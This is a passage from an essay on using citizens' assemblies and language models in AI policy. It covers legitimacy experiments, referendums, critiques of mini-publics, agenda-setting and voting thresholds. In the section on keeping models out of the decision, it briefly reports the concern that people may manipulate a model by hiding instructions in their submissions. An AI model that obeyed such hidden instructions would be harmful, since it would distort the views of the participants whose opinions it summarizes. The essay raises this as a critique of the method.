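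Public input did reach a commercial model, but the company decided how much. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) notes that some critics dismiss company-funded projects as "democracy-washing". The process is circular because a company can choose a question on which it would accept any answer, then cite the exercise as a reason no law is needed. It would be harder to accuse a company of this if it promised in advance to adopt any rule with, say, 60% support or publish its reasons for refusing.

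### Acceptance outside the room

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied whether people accept decisions they dislike. They ran a randomized experiment with 181 online workers on questions such as the minimum wage. An AI interviewed some of them, and some explored a display of other people's recorded experiences and predicted opinions. Those who used the display considered the process more legitimate, even though every participant saw decisions that went against their preferences. However, the decisions had no real effect, and the experiment did not test how outsiders react when they learn that an assembly has overruled them.

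Referendums are a better test. In 2004 an assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia recommended a new voting system. The government had promised beforehand to let voters decide, and the proposal won 57.7% of the vote in 2005 but needed 60%. Irish voters repealed a constitutional restriction on abortion in 2018, by about two to one, after a citizens' assembly had recommended changing it. Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, thinks ordinary politics was unlikely to produce such an outcome. In France, President Macron made a non-binding promise to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", then rejected three of the 149, and his government weakened many others.

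### Publics that last

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han cite France as evidence that enthusiasts for assemblies misunderstand democracy. They argue that people work out what they want in lasting groups, such as parties, churches and movements, which compete for power and learn to bargain. Losers accept defeat because they expect another chance. A mini-public, by contrast, brings strangers together for one conversation and then dissolves.

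One of their examples is the American formula for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors, scientists, patients and donor families argued about it for a decade before reaching a compromise most could accept. Another is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes Muslim centers, churches and child-care workers. Its members disagreed sharply when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. They had met regularly for years, and they stayed together. In 2023 they helped pass a large package of social laws.

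This objection is strong for AI. A standing coalition could have defended the AI laws that Colorado and the European Union later weakened, but an assembly that had disbanded could not have.

But lasting groups are slow, and they need money and members, so the power and voice channels can affect them. The work on kidneys took a decade. If the chance of passing an AI law fell by a tenth every year, about a third of it would remain after that long. Farrell and Han also allow citizen juries "an important subsidiary role". Ireland combined the two. An assembly made the recommendation, and parties and campaign groups then fought over it in public.

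### Keeping models out of the decision

Lazar and Manuali object to the AI more than to the assembly. They argue that a procedure for settling conflicts must be simple and open enough for the losers to check, as a majority vote is, and that a language model fails this test because nobody can trace how it got from the participants' opinions to its statement. They cite a project that used models to analyze public comments on American AI policy and found that the models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. They add that when more is at stake, people will try to manipulate the model, for instance by hiding instructions in their submissions. They also compare participants in the experiments to a jury with no interest in the case, for whom almost any method would work well.

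The charge of opacity only partly applies to the Habermas Machine, because the rule for counting the rankings is public and members vote on the drafts. Tessler and colleagues also propose showing members the predicted rankings so that members can correct them. But members can't vote for a good compromise that the model never drafted.

Lazar and Manuali would rather use AI in what they call the informal public sphere, to translate, explain policies and filter social media feeds. They concede that models can't yet be trusted with this. Such private use may pose a greater circularity risk than a slanted draft, because a hundred assembly members can read a draft together and challenge it.

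Their objection is strongest against replacing the participants with AI. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because human attention limits how many can take part. People who sent a representative would not have to face anyone they disagreed with, so they would have few opportunities to change their minds. An AI company would also probably supply the representatives. Sorota describes a safer use in Deschutes County, Oregon, where AI recorded and analyzed an assembly on youth homelessness so that outsiders could follow it, while the members themselves deliberated.

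### Who sets the question

Organizers can steer an assembly without changing its votes, for example by choosing its topics. Three of the four topics in Taiwan's assembly were about how platforms should use AI, and none was about whether they should use less of it. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly* records that officials discussed the results with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI after the assembly. It was sensible to ask the companies whether the ideas were feasible, but the citizens should have been there to respond to them.

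Supporters can reply that legislatures have agendas and lobbyists too, and that an assembly's materials are easier to inspect. Members could have the right to change the question and call their own experts. If AI companies paid for the assembly, the money could go through a central fund, like the one used to pay pollution auditors in Gujarat.

Organizers could also measure how much briefings steer participants by giving half of the groups a briefing written by the industry and the other half one written by its critics, then letting every group question the same experts. If support for a rule ended up at 70% in one half and 40% in the other, the result would mostly reflect who wrote the briefing.

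### Which job to give an assembly

The trials support using mini-publics for advice. Participants can learn and find common ground in a few hours, and their views are useful to officials who want them.

The trials don't support letting an assembly make the final decision. Volunteers are unrepresentative, voters can't remove them, and even a perfect lottery is imprecise. If 52% of the public favors a rule and a truly random assembly of 100 people votes on it without anyone changing their mind, supporters will be in the minority about 31% of the time. Requiring 60 votes to adopt a rule would prevent most cases where an assembly approves something the public opposes. With 48% public support, a rule would get that many votes only about 1% of the time.

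Letting assemblies put proposals on the legislature's agenda is a reasonable next step. A law could require legislators to vote on an assembly's proposal within six months. They could still reject it, but they would have to do so openly, and none of them would have to sponsor the bill and risk the kind of attack that Alex Bores faced. Industry could still lobby before the vote.

A more speculative use of assemblies is to review how trigger rules are applied, such as a law requiring audits of any model above a certain capability. Suppose a company says the capability test is flawed and the regulator grants it an exemption. A randomly selected assembly, convened that month, could have the power to suspend the exemption by 60 votes out of 100 until the legislature voted. Its members would judge whether the regulator had given good reasons, much as a jury weighs expert testimony, rather than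 test the model themselves. Before any country relied on this, researchers could present the same mock case to ten assemblies. If only five suspended the exemption, the outcome would depend too much on who was selected.
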